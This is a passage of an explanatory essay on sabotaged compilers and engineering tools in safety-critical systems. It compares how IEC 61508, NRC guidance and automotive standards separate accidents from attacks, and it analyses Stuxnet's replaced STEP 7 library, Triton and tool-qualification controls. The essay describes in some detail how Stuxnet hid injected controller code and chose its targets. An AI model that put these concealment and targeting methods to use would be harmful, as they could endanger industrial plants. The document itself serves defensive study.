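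The modified program passed all of sudo's tests. Later versions of LLVM and other compilers translated it correctly, but the targeted version compiled it into a program that gave administrator rights to any user. A review of the source would not have found a security flaw, because the source did not contain one. The contributor could also plausibly deny bad intent, because the fault was a bug that the compiler's developers had introduced by accident.

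Bauer and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their example. The new code was needlessly complicated, and they hoped that a reviewer would reject it. The backdoor also let everyone in, so on a system built with the targeted compiler, a single attempt by an unapproved user would reveal it.

Marcozzi and colleagues also studied this bug and found that it did not change the object code of any of the 307 packages they managed to build. By that measure it was about as harmless as a miscompilation bug can be, and it became dangerous only because somebody wrote source code to trigger it. A bug's effect on existing programs is therefore a poor guide to its value to an attacker.

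Nobody tampered with the compiler in this attack. It has an accidental fault of the kind that test suites and random testing look for, so each such bug that developers fix leaves one fewer for an attacker to use. Known-defect lists also help with security. A team that checks its source code against Arm's list would find code that meets every condition of a listed defect, whether the programmer wrote it maliciously or by accident.

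Safety practice can also make this attack easier. Vendors freeze qualified compilers and support them for years, which gives an attacker a stable target with published defects. Regehr's *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* advises compiler developers to fix miscompilation bugs quickly and to consider adding the fixes to older versions still in use. But each new compiler version requires more qualification work for a safety project, so a team may prefer to keep a version with a known bug that it can avoid.

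Vendors can search for code that relies on a bug. In a reply to Regehr's post, an employee of the compiler vendor IAR Systems wrote that for more than 10 years the company had occasionally built special compilers that report when a program would have triggered a bug the company had since fixed. The employee thought doing this for every bug in the production compiler would be a maintenance nightmare.

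Another defence is to build the program with several compilers, run the versions side by side and compare their behaviour. *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor* (Cadar, Pina and Regehr, 2015) applies this to the altered sudo. The method assumes that the compilers don't all share the bug. This is reasonable for accidental faults, since Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output from a Csmith program.

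## How safety committees and regulators separated accident from attack

The committee behind IEC 61508 knew that people might interfere with safety systems on purpose. The scope of the first edition, from 1998, ends by excluding the precautions needed to stop "unauthorized persons damaging, and/or otherwise adversely affecting" functional safety. The committee gave no reason there and did not refer readers to another standard.

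### What changed in IEC 61508 in 2010

IEC's marked-up comparison of the two editions shows that the committee kept this exclusion in 2010 but added new items around it. Item k requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard and risk analysis, across all relevant phases of the system's life. A note refers readers to other standards for more detail, including IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems. Under item m, IEC 61508 does not specify requirements for any security policies or services the system may need.

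Ladkin's *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes the clauses that put this into practice. Clause 7.4.2.3 of Part 1 requires ("shall") the team to determine the hazards of the plant and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If the team considers a security threat reasonably foreseeable, the clause only recommends ("should") a security threats analysis. If the team has identified threats, clause 7.5.2.2 likewise recommends a vulnerability analysis, from which the team can specify security requirements.

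A team applying this to the plant whose relief valve depends on `limit_pressure` would identify a ruptured vessel as a hazard and consider who might cause one deliberately. An intruder on the control network is an obvious candidate. A thorough team might also consider someone tampering with the compiler, since item k covers all relevant phases. But clause 7.4.2.3 concerns the plant and its control system, which don't include the compiler.

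The concern with malevolent action does not seem to extend to the tool clause of Part 3, clause 7.4.4, either. Ladkin lists the cybersecurity provisions in the three parts of the standard that contain requirements, and clause 7.4.4 is not among them. The list includes none from Part 2 and only one from Part 3, in an annex about the safety manual for a ready-made software element. That manual has to describe any security measures the supplier may have taken. The list isn't quite exhaustive, because it leaves out item k, but it fits what clause 7.4.4 asks for, which is evidence that a tool conforms to its specification. A team can therefore conclude that sabotage is foreseeable and still qualify its compiler without taking sabotage into account.

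IEC 61511, a standard for process plants derived from IEC 61508, goes further. Its 2016 edition requires a security risk assessment that describes threats such as intentional attacks on application programs "and related software", and that considers design and implementation as well as operation. An example in the accompanying guidelines includes virus checking on the engineering console, the computer used to change the plant's programs. Virus checking would help against known malware but probably not against a compiler altered for a single target. Ladkin notes that IEC 61511 leaves the software of these systems to Part 3 of IEC 61508, so clause 7.4.4 still applies to the team.

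Ladkin concludes that neither standard's measures are enough to eliminate any of the weaknesses that the research institute Chatham House reported at nuclear plants in 2015. One was software updates that contained malware.

### Guidance on connecting safety and security

IEC has also published a technical report, IEC TR 63069 (2019), on how the two kinds of standard should fit together. Under its guiding principles, security measures should protect safety functions, safety measures should not undermine security, and the two should be compatible. The report describes a "security environment", an area in which security measures keep threats away from the safety functions. This approach keeps the two disciplines separate and gives each a defined responsibility towards the other. A compromised compiler is hard to fit into this approach, because its dangerous output enters the protected area as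 the plant's own approved software.

For cars, Part 2 of the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety, cybersecurity and other related disciplines. A security engineer who learns of a tampered compiler release can use these channels to warn the safety team. But the requirement does not change how the team rates tools under clause 11. Someone has to raise a specific concern, and the team must then decide whether it still has a high degree of confidence in its checks.

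### How the US nuclear regulator divided the subject

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) left a much fuller record of its reasons, because it first put safety and cybersecurity in the same guide and later separated them. The NRC staff report *Cybersecurity Audits Alongside a Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Review* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) recounts the history.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to deal with certain cybersecurity vulnerabilities. In January 2006 it added cybersecurity to Regulatory Guide 1.152, its guide to computers in reactor safety systems. Nine new positions covered the system's life from concept to retirement. Several commenters objected to including this material in the guide, but the NRC's advisory committee supported it, according to a letter from the committee.

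In 2009 the NRC issued a separate Cybersecurity Rule, 10 CFR 73.54. Among other things, it requires plants to protect their digital systems from attacks that would compromise the integrity of software. Regulatory Guide 5.71, issued in January 2010, explained how to comply. Plants now had two guides on protecting the same safety systems from attack, and Lee and colleagues report that this caused confusion.

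The NRC resolved the overlap by taking attackers out of the safety guide. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2010), a public notice of the proposed revision, explains that the draft no longer refers to cybersecurity or to protection against "a malicious, intelligent adversary". The final version, the NRC's *Criteria for Use of Computers in Safety Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011), became Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.152. It produced the following division:

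| | Regulatory Guide 1.152, Revision 3 | 10 CFR 73.54 and Regulatory Guide 5.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Unwanted code, inadvertent access, undesirable behaviour of connected systems | Malicious acts by an adversary |
| Phases | Concept to factory testing | Initial design to retirement |
| NRC's check | Licensing review of the design | Inspection, currently after installation |
| Responsible office | Nuclear Reactor Regulation | Nuclear Security and Incident Response |

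The NRC deleted from the safety guide the four positions on installation, operation, maintenance and retirement, because the cybersecurity programmes required by the new rule covered them. It kept the five positions on earlier phases but rewrote them to address non-malicious events.

The rewritten guide calls for a "secure development environment", with physical, logical and programmatic controls that keep "unwanted, unneeded and undocumented functionality" out of the safety system during development. The NRC states that the guide is not intended to address whether its protective features can thwart malicious cyberattacks. Yet the guide's examples of undocumented code include "backdoor coding", and the NRC expects developers to account for hidden functions and test for undocumented ones, for instance by scanning. A reviewer can therefore look for a backdoor without considering who might have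 put it there.

This could expose extra code planted by a careless insider. It is less useful against the compiler that writes 95 instead of 80, because that change adds no function to find.

The division also means that the NRC may have nobody looking for a compromised compiler when it does its damage. A vendor compiles the safety software before factory testing. During that period, safety reviewers consider the development environment but do not evaluate protection against attack. Security inspectors do consider attack, but they normally examine the system after it is installed in the plant. The gap is partial, because plants' cybersecurity plans include controls for the design phases and a plant can write security requirements into its contract with the vendor.

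The NRC has kept the division. Its draft of Revision 4, *Criteria for Programmable Digital Devices in Safety-Related Systems of Nuclear Power Plants* (2022), again leaves malicious cyberattacks to 10 CFR 73.54. The NRC issued the final version in July 2023. According to Lee and colleagues, it replaces the guide's own text on secure development with an endorsement of an IEEE standard that had adopted the same criteria.

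### Does another standard cover attacks?

The most clearly stated reason in the documents for separating accidents from deliberate attacks is that other rules cover attacks. The NRC didn't want its regulations to duplicate each other or appear to conflict. IEC's 2010 note about other standards suggests similar thinking, but doesn't explicitly give it as the reason for the separation.

This explains the NRC's decision better than IEC's. The NRC's safety guide continued to cover attacks until the NRC had replacement guidance. IEC excluded precautions against unauthorised people in 1998, about a decade before it published the first parts of IEC 62443. That series may explain why IEC kept the exclusion in 2010, but not why IEC adopted it.

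Leaving attacks to another standard is sensible if that standard covers development tools and somebody applies it to them. Under IEC 61508, applying it depends on the team deciding that an attack is reasonably foreseeable and then following a recommendation to analyse it.

### An attacker has no failure rate

Safety engineers usually define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that probability is the wrong concept for attacks. A flaw nobody knows about causes harm only as often as the system happens to enter the dangerous state. Once somebody knows how to trigger it, the danger depends on people's motives, skills and access. These can change while the engineering stays the same, as in Ladkin's example of an attacker who wants to do damage after arguing with a lover.

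Ladkin makes this argument about security risk in general, and neither the IEC nor the NRC gives it as the reason for dividing the standards. Lee and colleagues come closest in the nuclear field, observing that reliability measures, such as the average time between failures, usually exclude failures caused by malicious actions.

The argument supports keeping sabotage out of failure-rate calculations, but it is a weak reason to leave sabotage out of the tool rules, because IEC 61508 already covers faults that engineers can't express as a rate. In the introduction to the 2010 edition, IEC acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. A team may instead claim that a safety function achieves its target failure rate if the team has met all the standard's requirements. The tool classes T1, T2 and T3 do not depend on a failure rate either.

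Ladkin also proposes an alternative to probability, which is to rate a vulnerability by how few barriers remain between it and an attack:

1. Nobody knows about the vulnerability.
2. Somebody knows about it, but there is no known way to exploit it.
3. A method of exploiting it exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the system.
5. The exploit is in the system and only has to run.

The analyst combines this level with the severity of the hazard. They also record whether an attack would modify the system or only misuse its normal functions, and whether a person must trigger the attack.

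Suppose somebody has written the altered compiler, and the plant's engineers download their tools without checking where the files came from. The vulnerability is then at level 4. It rises to level 5 when the plant installs software containing the wrong limit, which needs no further action by the attacker. If the engineers instead compare each download with a checksum from a trustworthy source, they block this route and lower the level to 3, unless the attacker has another way in. They can assess the level without estimating how likely the attack is.

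### Expertise, speed and the number of ordinary bugs

The remaining reasons are inferences, because neither IEC nor the NRC puts them forward as grounds for the division.

Safety assessors lack information about attackers. A specialist in valves and control software may not know which groups are targeting chemical plants or what those groups can do. Yet under clause 7.4.2.3, the safety team is already expected to judge whether malevolent action is reasonably foreseeable. A team that knows little about attackers might well decide that it isn't, and nothing would then prompt it to consult anyone who knows more.

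The nuclear rules define the adversary centrally. Plants must protect their systems against attacks up to a "design basis threat", so each plant doesn't have to estimate who might attack it. A committee could do something similar for tools by requiring teams to assume, for example, that an intruder can replace a file on a public download server. Teams could take simple precautions against that intruder without secret intelligence.

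Attacks also change faster than safety certificates. The first two editions of IEC 61508 appeared 12 years apart, but an attacker can use a newly discovered weakness within days. The NRC's separation of licensing from cybersecurity partly reflects this difference, since licensing ends with factory testing while a plant's cybersecurity programme continues throughout operation.

This is a strong reason for keeping lists of current threats out of a safety standard, but a weaker one for leaving out basic precautions against a compromised tool. Thompson's compiler backdoor dates from 1984 and would work in much the same way today, so a requirement to establish where a compiler came from would not go out of date every few months.

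The most persuasive practical reason to focus on accidental bugs is probably how numerous they are. Random tests by Yang and colleagues showed that such bugs are common even in widely used compilers, whereas publicly known sabotage of engineering tools is rare. A committee with limited time would naturally start with bugs, but their frequency alone does not determine how much attention sabotage deserves.

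Suppose, for illustration, that a compiler bug affects the safety software of one project in 1,000, and that one in 100 of these bugs is dangerous. One project in 100,000 then has a dangerous bug. If sabotage also affects one project in 100,000 and is always dangerous, it creates as much danger as the bugs, even though bugs are 100 times more common. Now suppose that testing catches 98% of the dangerous bugs but none of the sabotage, because the attacker designed it to pass the tests. Sabotage then accounts for 50 times as much of the remaining danger as the bugs do.

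The real figures are unknown, and the share of projects with sabotaged tools may be far lower. But as tests get better at catching accidental faults, the original number of bugs becomes a worse guide to the remaining danger.

### The case for considering attack in the safety argument

Robin Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud take the opposing view in their 2013 paper, *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*. They examine how security affects an existing safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They consider a safety case incomplete if it ignores security.

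In the safety case for a relief valve, engineers might argue that the software opens the valve above 80 bar because the source is correct, the compiler is qualified and the tests passed. Each step assumes that nobody has tampered with the tools or the results. If someone has, whatever their motive, the valve can stay shut and the vessel can burst, even if the tampering is classified as a security matter.

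Ladkin's analysis of how attacks affect safety supports this view. An intruder can create a hazard, make an existing one more frequent or disable the function that protects against it. In one of Ladkin's examples, the safety analysis assumes a reactor overheats no more than once a year, but an intruder makes it overheat every day. The hazard is then 365 times more frequent than assumed, although nobody made an error in the calculation.

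The figures in a safety case therefore hold only if nobody attacks the system. For a SIL 3 function that operates continuously, the highest permitted rate of dangerous failure is one in 10 million hours, or roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance per year. If the chance of successful sabotage in a year were 1 in 100, sabotage would dominate the risk and the SIL 3 figure would be badly misleading. The safety claim depends on the probability of sabotage being small, even if the team doesn't know that probability exactly.

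Before the final guide appeared, the NRC's own advisory committee opposed separating safety from cybersecurity. Its chairman, Abdel-Khalik (2011), wrote in *Draft Final Revision 3 of Regulatory Guide 1.152* that a system's ability to withstand attack depends on its hardware and software architecture, so engineers should consider attack at every stage of design. The committee believed the "deliberate separation" of safety and cybersecurity hindered this, and recommended that the NRC delay the revision until it had made several changes.

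The NRC made some of the changes the committee requested. The final guide refers designers to the defensive architecture in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which puts safety systems at the most protected level and allows them at most one-way communication with lower levels. But the NRC kept the statements limiting what safety reviewers would examine, which the committee had asked it to delete. If a plant describes cybersecurity features in its application, the reviewers check only that these features do not harm the safety system's reliability or its ability to do its job, not whether the features would stop an attacker.

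Later experience supports part of the committee's concern. Lee and colleagues warn that a plant that addresses cybersecurity only after the design may have to add external protection, or even redesign the system and submit it for safety review again. In 2018 the NRC instructed its safety reviewers to pass cybersecurity concerns to their security colleagues, and in 2021 it added cybersecurity to an inspection procedure for major digital upgrades. By 2024 it was exploring cybersecurity audits in parallel with the safety review, but its staff still had no guidance for conducting them.

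Defenders of separation can reply that a merged standard would overload both disciplines. Lee and colleagues expect the people who assess the security impact of a change at a nuclear plant to have working knowledge of digital technology, operations, engineering, nuclear safety, physical security, cybersecurity and emergency preparedness. Few individuals know all of these, so plants use a team. If every safety assessor also had to judge attacks, some would do it badly, and the extra work could take time away from finding accidental faults, which they are good at. Security specialists would face the same problem if they had to handle failure rates and hazard analysis. The confusion over the two nuclear guides also suggests that covering a subject twice can make responsibilities less clear.

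This is a convincing objection to merging the standards, but the advisory committee did not ask for that. It wanted the safety guide to refer to the security guide, and the two groups of reviewers to coordinate their work. A comparable change to the tool clause of IEC 61508 could be short, requiring the team to confirm that each T2 or T3 tool is the file the vendor released, and referring to a security standard for protection of the vendor's development. A safety assessor could check the first requirement without knowing anything about attackers, although this check would not cover changes made before release.

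## Stuxnet: a compromised engineering tool for industrial controllers

Checking that a tool's files match those its vendor released would have exposed Stuxnet, the best-known sabotage of an engineering tool. Stuxnet was malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and an antivirus company in Belarus discovered it in 2010. It replaced one component of the software that engineers used to program the plant's controllers. The altered software then added harmful code to selected controllers and hid that code from anyone who inspected them with the same software.

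The *Stuxnet Dossier* from the security company Symantec (final version, 2011) explains how the malware worked. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) also describes the plant and what the attackers were trying to do to it.

### Programming an industrial controller

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that controls industrial equipment. Many times a second, it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs, such as valves and motors. It has no screen or keyboard, so engineers write its program on an ordinary Windows PC, often a laptop, using software from the controller's manufacturer.

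Engineers programmed the Siemens controllers at Natanz with STEP 7. *Stuxnet* (OMurchu, 2010) explains that STEP 7 compiles the engineer's program into code for the controller and transfers it. The engineer can then disconnect the PC, and the controller runs on its own.

Engineers can also use STEP 7 to read the program back from the controller, either to find a fault or to confirm that the controller holds the right version. Reading and writing programs use the same library (a file of shared routines), which handles communication between the PC and the controller.

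### The replaced library

Stuxnet renamed this library and installed its own version under the original name. The replacement offered the same 109 functions. Symantec found that it forwarded calls to 93 of them straight to the genuine library, so most of STEP 7 worked as before. It intercepted calls to the other 16, including those for writing, reading and listing blocks of code on the controller.

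When the replacement found a suitable controller, it added several blocks and inserted a few instructions at the start of the main program, so that the attackers' code ran first in every cycle. If an engineer listed the blocks on the controller, the replacement left out the added ones. If the engineer read back the main program, the replacement removed the inserted instructions from the copy before STEP 7 displayed it, and if the engineer sent a new version, it inserted them again on the way. Reloading a correct program from the infected PC therefore did not fix the controller.

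The engineer's source code and the code that STEP 7 compiled from it remained correct. Stuxnet introduced the fault during the transfer, one step later than in the `limit_pressure` example.

### Which controllers it attacked

By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. But the version then in circulation attacked only one model of controller, and only if the configuration included a particular network module and at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, apparently one in Tehran and one in Finland. Other plants could use an infected copy of STEP 7 without triggering this attack.

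On a matching controller, the added code monitored the motors until they had run at their normal frequency, between 807 and 1,210 Hz, for about 13 days. It then raised the frequency to 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes and let normal operation resume. About 27 days later, it lowered the frequency to 2 Hz and brought it back up, which took 50 minutes. Langner explains that the higher speed put more stress on the centrifuges' rotors. Slowing down and speeding up took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate and can break.

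The 13-day delay would have defeated many tests of the finished system. A team could have loaded the program, run the real equipment for a week and found nothing wrong. Aviation relies on this kind of testing to guard against a bad compiler.

Operators would not have seen the speed changes on their screens either, although Symantec and Langner disagree about why. Symantec says Stuxnet replayed recorded normal frequencies to the monitoring software. Langner says this attack suspended the plant's own program, so the values in the controller's memory stopped updating and the screens kept showing the last normal ones.

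An earlier version, submitted to an online malware-scanning service in 2007, came closer to the example of the relief valve. It attacked the centrifuges' protection system, which normally opened an exhaust valve whenever the pressure in a group of centrifuges exceeded a limit. The attack blocked the normal outflow of gas and kept the exhaust valves shut. Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that it kept them shut by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that dangerous pressures registered as normal. Given false readings like these, even a perfectly compiled `limit_pressure` would keep its valve shut. Meanwhile, the malware replayed 21 seconds of recorded readings in a loop to the operators' screens and the software alarms.

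How much damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual rate of breakage would explain, and suggests Stuxnet as a possible cause. Langner cautions that no outsider knows how many controllers it infected. He argues that the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually and make the damage look like poor reliability, and estimates that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack.

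### One tool that both writes and checks

In IEC 61508 terms, transferring code to a controller is a T3 function, and reading it back for verification is a T2 function. Stuxnet corrupted both functions in STEP 7 by replacing one file.

A team applying clause 7.4.4 would need a countermeasure against the failure "the tool writes the wrong code to the controller". Reading the code back and comparing it with the original seems a natural choice. This works well if electrical interference corrupts a byte during the transfer, because a second accident is very unlikely to restore the correct value during the read-back.

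The check is much weaker against a fault in the library used for both writing and reading, and such a fault can be accidental. Suppose a bug makes the library swap the two bytes of a 16-bit number whenever it writes or reads one. A pressure limit of 80 then reaches the controller as 20,480, and the valve never opens. When the engineer reads the program back, the library swaps the bytes again and the screen shows 80. So even a team that considers only accidents has a reason to ask whether the check is independent. Stuxnet was designed to hide changes from the engineer in the same way, but for whole blocks of code.

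Symantec notes that an engineer could recognise an infected controller by examining its main program in a clean environment. This could be a second PC that also ran STEP 7, as long as its copy was genuine. However, *Stuxnet 0.5*, Symantec's analysis of the early version, describes how that version spread through infected STEP 7 project archives. Opening the project on the clean PC to make the comparison could therefore have infected that PC too. Comparing plain-text listings of the code would avoid this problem.

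Evidence that did not pass through STEP 7 could also have revealed the attack. In tests at Langner's laboratory, Siemens monitoring software infected with Stuxnet queried the controllers every five seconds for data that the legitimate program did not contain. The laboratory considers this traffic impossible to miss in a proper test. Langner also thinks staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 machines slow almost to a stop if they had taken off their ear protection.

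### Qualification evidence for a different program

Suppose a team had qualified a genuine copy of STEP 7 for safety work before Stuxnet reached its PC. It could have used the three main kinds of evidence:

- **A record of use.** Engineers at many plants had programmed controllers successfully with this version.
- **Validation.** The team had tested the functions it needed and recorded the version, the test cases and the results.
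- **An assessment of the development process.** An auditor had found Siemens's methods satisfactory.

All of this could have been true and carefully documented, but it described the program Siemens wrote. After the infection, the team was running a different program, in which the attackers had written the part that communicated with the controllers.

More evidence of the same kinds would probably not have revealed the difference. Other users of infected copies would have kept reporting success because their controllers did not match the trigger. Repeating the validation on the infected PC would have tested the altered program, but a simple test controller without 33 frequency converters would not have set off the attack on the motors. Even if the test had set it off, the testers would have needed a clean PC to see the added code. Another audit would have examined Siemens, whose released product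 was sound.

There was no evidence that the files on the PC were those of the qualified program. Checking every file against a list of checksums from the genuine installation would have exposed the replaced library. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, later published the malicious library's checksum and warned that the file had the same name as the original. Langner points out that engineers could find an infected PC without a checksum by using Windows' file search to look for the renamed original.

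Both of these methods depend on somebody having already analysed Stuxnet, whereas comparing the files with a list of genuine checksums does not, which is a large advantage against malware made for a single target. Antivirus companies had the 2007 sample for about six years before identifying it as malware, because their products looked for known threats.

Malware that controls Windows can defeat a checksum comparison by hiding or disguising files, and Stuxnet did hide some of its files on USB drives. It is safer to start the PC from a separate, trusted disk before calculating the checksums. Digital signatures show who issued a file, but Stuxnet's Windows drivers carried valid signatures that the attackers had made with certificates stolen from two hardware companies. For a STEP 7 library, the check should therefore require Siemens's signature, not just any signature that Windows accepts.

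### Compromise at the vendor or at the user's site

Stuxnet altered a sound tool after installation. An insider or intruder can also compromise a tool before the vendor ships it, by changing its source code or the system that builds it. This happened with SolarWinds and XZ Utils, though neither is a safety tool. Compromise before release calls for different controls than tampering after installation.

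| Control | Tool compromised at the vendor | Tool altered at the user's site |
|---|---|---|
| Security and code review in the vendor's development | Can prevent or detect it | No effect |
| Comparing installed files with the vendor's checksums | No effect, because the checksums match the compromised files | Detects it, if the team repeats the comparison after installation |
| Restricting access to the engineering PC | No effect | Makes it harder |
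| Reading the controller from a separate PC | Needs a different tool, because every copy is compromised | Works with a genuine copy of the same tool |
| A mechanical relief valve | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

A team that compared STEP 7's checksums on the day it arrived would have found a genuine product and recorded a correct installation. Stuxnet could have replaced the library the next day, so the team would have needed to repeat the comparison, ideally each time before programming a controller.

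Restricting access is difficult. Langner describes how the attackers reached Natanz through contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and carried laptops and USB sticks to its most critical systems. Disconnecting the plant from the internet did not block this route. Contractors also work for other clients, which helps explain how Stuxnet spread around the world.

A vendor can help protect its tool at the user's site, for instance by making the software refuse to load libraries the vendor has not signed. Langner reports that Siemens at first disputed that its engineering software had any vulnerabilities, and patched one two years later. In November 2013, there was still no patch to stop malware from replacing the library. Langner's explanation is that Stuxnet mostly used features of the control system that worked as designed, and vendors are slower to change such features than to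 fix bugs.

### Triton

Triton, also known as TRISIS and HatMan, directly attacked Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) places the attacks at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017 and attributes them to a Russian government research institute. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), by the industrial security company Dragos, notes that controllers of this kind have to meet IEC 61508.

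Engineers program these controllers with Schneider Electric's TriStation software. Unlike with Stuxnet, there is no public evidence that the Triton attackers altered the engineering software, although they worked from a computer on the plant's safety network. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), which the US cybersecurity agency prepared with Schneider Electric's help, describes a separate tool that could program the controller "without the TS software". The attackers had written their own version of the protocol that TriStation uses. The protocol was undocumented, but CISA thinks that they could have worked it out from a similar published protocol, other manufacturers' documentation and recorded network traffic. The controller did not verify the identity of whoever sent it commands.

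Dragos found that the attackers had disguised their program as Triconex software for analysing logs. This may have fooled someone looking through the files on the PC. It did not change the vendor's tool, TriStation, so comparing TriStation's files with checksums of the genuine ones would have revealed nothing. A check for programs that did not belong on the PC could have found the attackers' program.

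Triton also shows that reading the program back has limits even with a sound tool. The malware used a temporary program to change the in-memory copy of the controller's built-in software, then overwrote the temporary program with one that did nothing. An engineer who read back the controller's programs with a genuine copy of TriStation might have noticed the leftover program, but probably not the change to the built-in software.

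A Triconex controller has three processors that run the same program and vote on the outputs, so two working processors can outvote a faulty one. This protects against random hardware failures, but not against an attacker who loads the same malicious program into all three, because their outputs will still match.

According to the FBI, bugs in the Triton malware caused an anomaly that several controllers detected, and the plant automatically entered a safe state. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the attack. When CISA tested the malware, repeated attempts to load the malicious program made at least one processor fail. Safety mechanisms designed for accidental errors caught this attack only because the attackers had made such errors, and a better-tested version might not have triggered the shutdown.

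The most direct protection was a key switch on the controller, which blocked changes to the controller's program when set to "run". Dragos reports that the plant had left it set to "program" during operation. The switch had to be set to "run" before the attack, because CISA found that the malware, once installed, accepted commands in any key position.

CISA's *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module* repeats advice from Schneider Electric, including to raise an alarm whenever the key is in the program position, to keep safety systems on isolated networks, and never to connect a TriStation PC to any other network. These precautions would help against both an altered tool and an attacker who bypasses the tool.

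Newer Triconex controllers check digital certificates before they accept programming. This can keep out an unknown computer on the network, but CISA calls it at best a stopgap, since the certificates are on the engineering PC and an attacker who controls that PC could use them.

### Attacks on industrial controllers in 2026

Attackers still use the programming connections of industrial controllers. In August 2026, US agencies, including the National Security Agency and CISA, warned of a campaign against Siemens S7 controllers (Kovacs, 2026, *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors*). Stuxnet attacked the same product family. *AI-backed campaign targeting vulnerable Siemens S7 devices, CISA and FBI warn* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attackers were developing scripts disguised as legitimate software, and lists energy and water among the targeted industries. Such scripts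 are closer to Triton's imitation log software than to Stuxnet's replacement library.

According to Industrial Cyber Brief's *CyberAv3ngers now target safety controls on exposed controllers* (December 2026), the security research group Unit 42 found that the hacking group CyberAv3ngers had moved from defacing operators' screens to manipulating safety controls. The victims were water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain with control systems reachable from the internet. Over 18 months, Unit 42 identified more than 65 hosts across 11 network ports associated with engineering software and industrial protocols.

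An attacker who can reach a controller from the internet may not need to compromise the tool that programs it. Langner warned in 2013 that attackers could send malicious code straight to networked controllers without going through an engineer's PC. Altering the tool is more attractive when the plant is well isolated, because the engineer then carries the attack past the barriers.

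## What the security standards require of development tools

Safety standards leave attacks to security standards, so protection against a tool like the altered STEP 7 has to come from security rules. Cars, industrial control systems and aircraft each have a security standard, and the European Union has added a law on software products in general. Most of the requirements in these rules either keep attackers away from a tool or show that nobody changed it on its way to the user.

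### The tool clause in ISO/SAE 21434

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers the security of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. Carmakers have a commercial reason to follow it. A 2020 United Nations regulation makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new vehicles in a growing number of countries, according to *Compiler Tool Qualification for Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, a Telematics Wire article by Gerard Vink of the compiler vendor TASKING. The regulation does not mention the standard, but a company can use compliance with the standard to demonstrate compliance with the regulation.

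The requirement for tools is one sentence long. Tools that can influence the cybersecurity of a vehicle system or component "shall be managed".

Sources disagree about which clause contains this sentence. Eclipse S-CORE cites 5.4.5 and Vink cites 5.4.7. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO/SAE 21434:2021* (2026), which goes through the published edition clause by clause, confirms 5.4.5. In that edition, 5.4.7 covers the audit of the organisation.

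Clause 5.4.5 covers tools for development, production and maintenance, such as static checkers, the devices that load software into a car at the factory, and diagnostic tools in repair shops. A note suggests four ways to manage them, among which a company may choose: following the user manual and its list of errors, protecting against unintended use, controlling who has access, and authenticating the tool. The standard also expects evidence that using tools does not harm cybersecurity, but it has no equivalent of the tool confidence levels in ISO 26262 and no list of qualification methods.

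Authentication is the most useful of the four against the compiler that writes 95 instead of 80 in `limit_pressure`. A brake controller team that verifies the vendor's digital signature before each build will notice if an intruder has replaced the compiler on the build server, but not if an insider altered it before the vendor signed it. The manual's error list helps only against attacks that exploit a known compiler bug.

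The same clause recommends that companies stay able to reproduce the environment they need to handle security incidents, including the compilers, until support for the product ends. If a car's valve stays shut at 90 bar five years after production, investigators can also run the archived compiler on the archived source and inspect the object code. But the archived compiler is the altered one, and the company may use it to build every update in the meantime.

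### How Eclipse S-CORE applies the clause

The standard gives so little guidance that companies have to work out their own procedure. The open-source project Eclipse S-CORE publishes its own, which treats threats the same way as malfunctions.

Under Eclipse S-CORE's *Tool Management Plan*, the team first asks whether a malfunction or threat could violate a safety or security requirement. If so, it asks whether existing measures would reliably detect or prevent the problem. If they would not, the tool gets the confidence level LOW and needs qualification. All other tools get HIGH. The plan allows only validation as a qualification method.

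The project's other documents follow the same pattern. One of the 16 questions in Eclipse S-CORE's *Tool Verification Report Review Checklist* is whether the report describes threats to the tool. The project's *Tool Management Work Products* adds topics to consider, including access control and protection against malware.

Eclipse S-CORE's *Tool Verification Report Template* gives the example of a documentation generator. The threat is that somebody gains access and runs a manipulated version of the tool or changes its input files. The template lists two countermeasures: access control through roles assigned in GitHub, and a comparison of the generated text with the original. The comparison checks the tool's actual output, and it is practical because a person can read both texts. Comparing a compiler's input with its output takes far more work.

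Eclipse S-CORE's reports on its compiler and build system assess safety but not yet security. The *QCC Compiler Verification Report* is a draft about a BlackBerry compiler that the project uses for safety-related software. Its safety table lists six possible malfunctions, including an object file that is correctly formed but has the wrong meaning, as happens to `limit_pressure`. The team found no existing measure against this malfunction and concluded that the compiler needs qualification. The report's heading marks the compiler as relevant to security, but every cell in the security table reads "TBD". The *Bazel Verification Report*, on the build system, assesses 14 malfunctions and finds that eight require qualification, but its security table is also empty.

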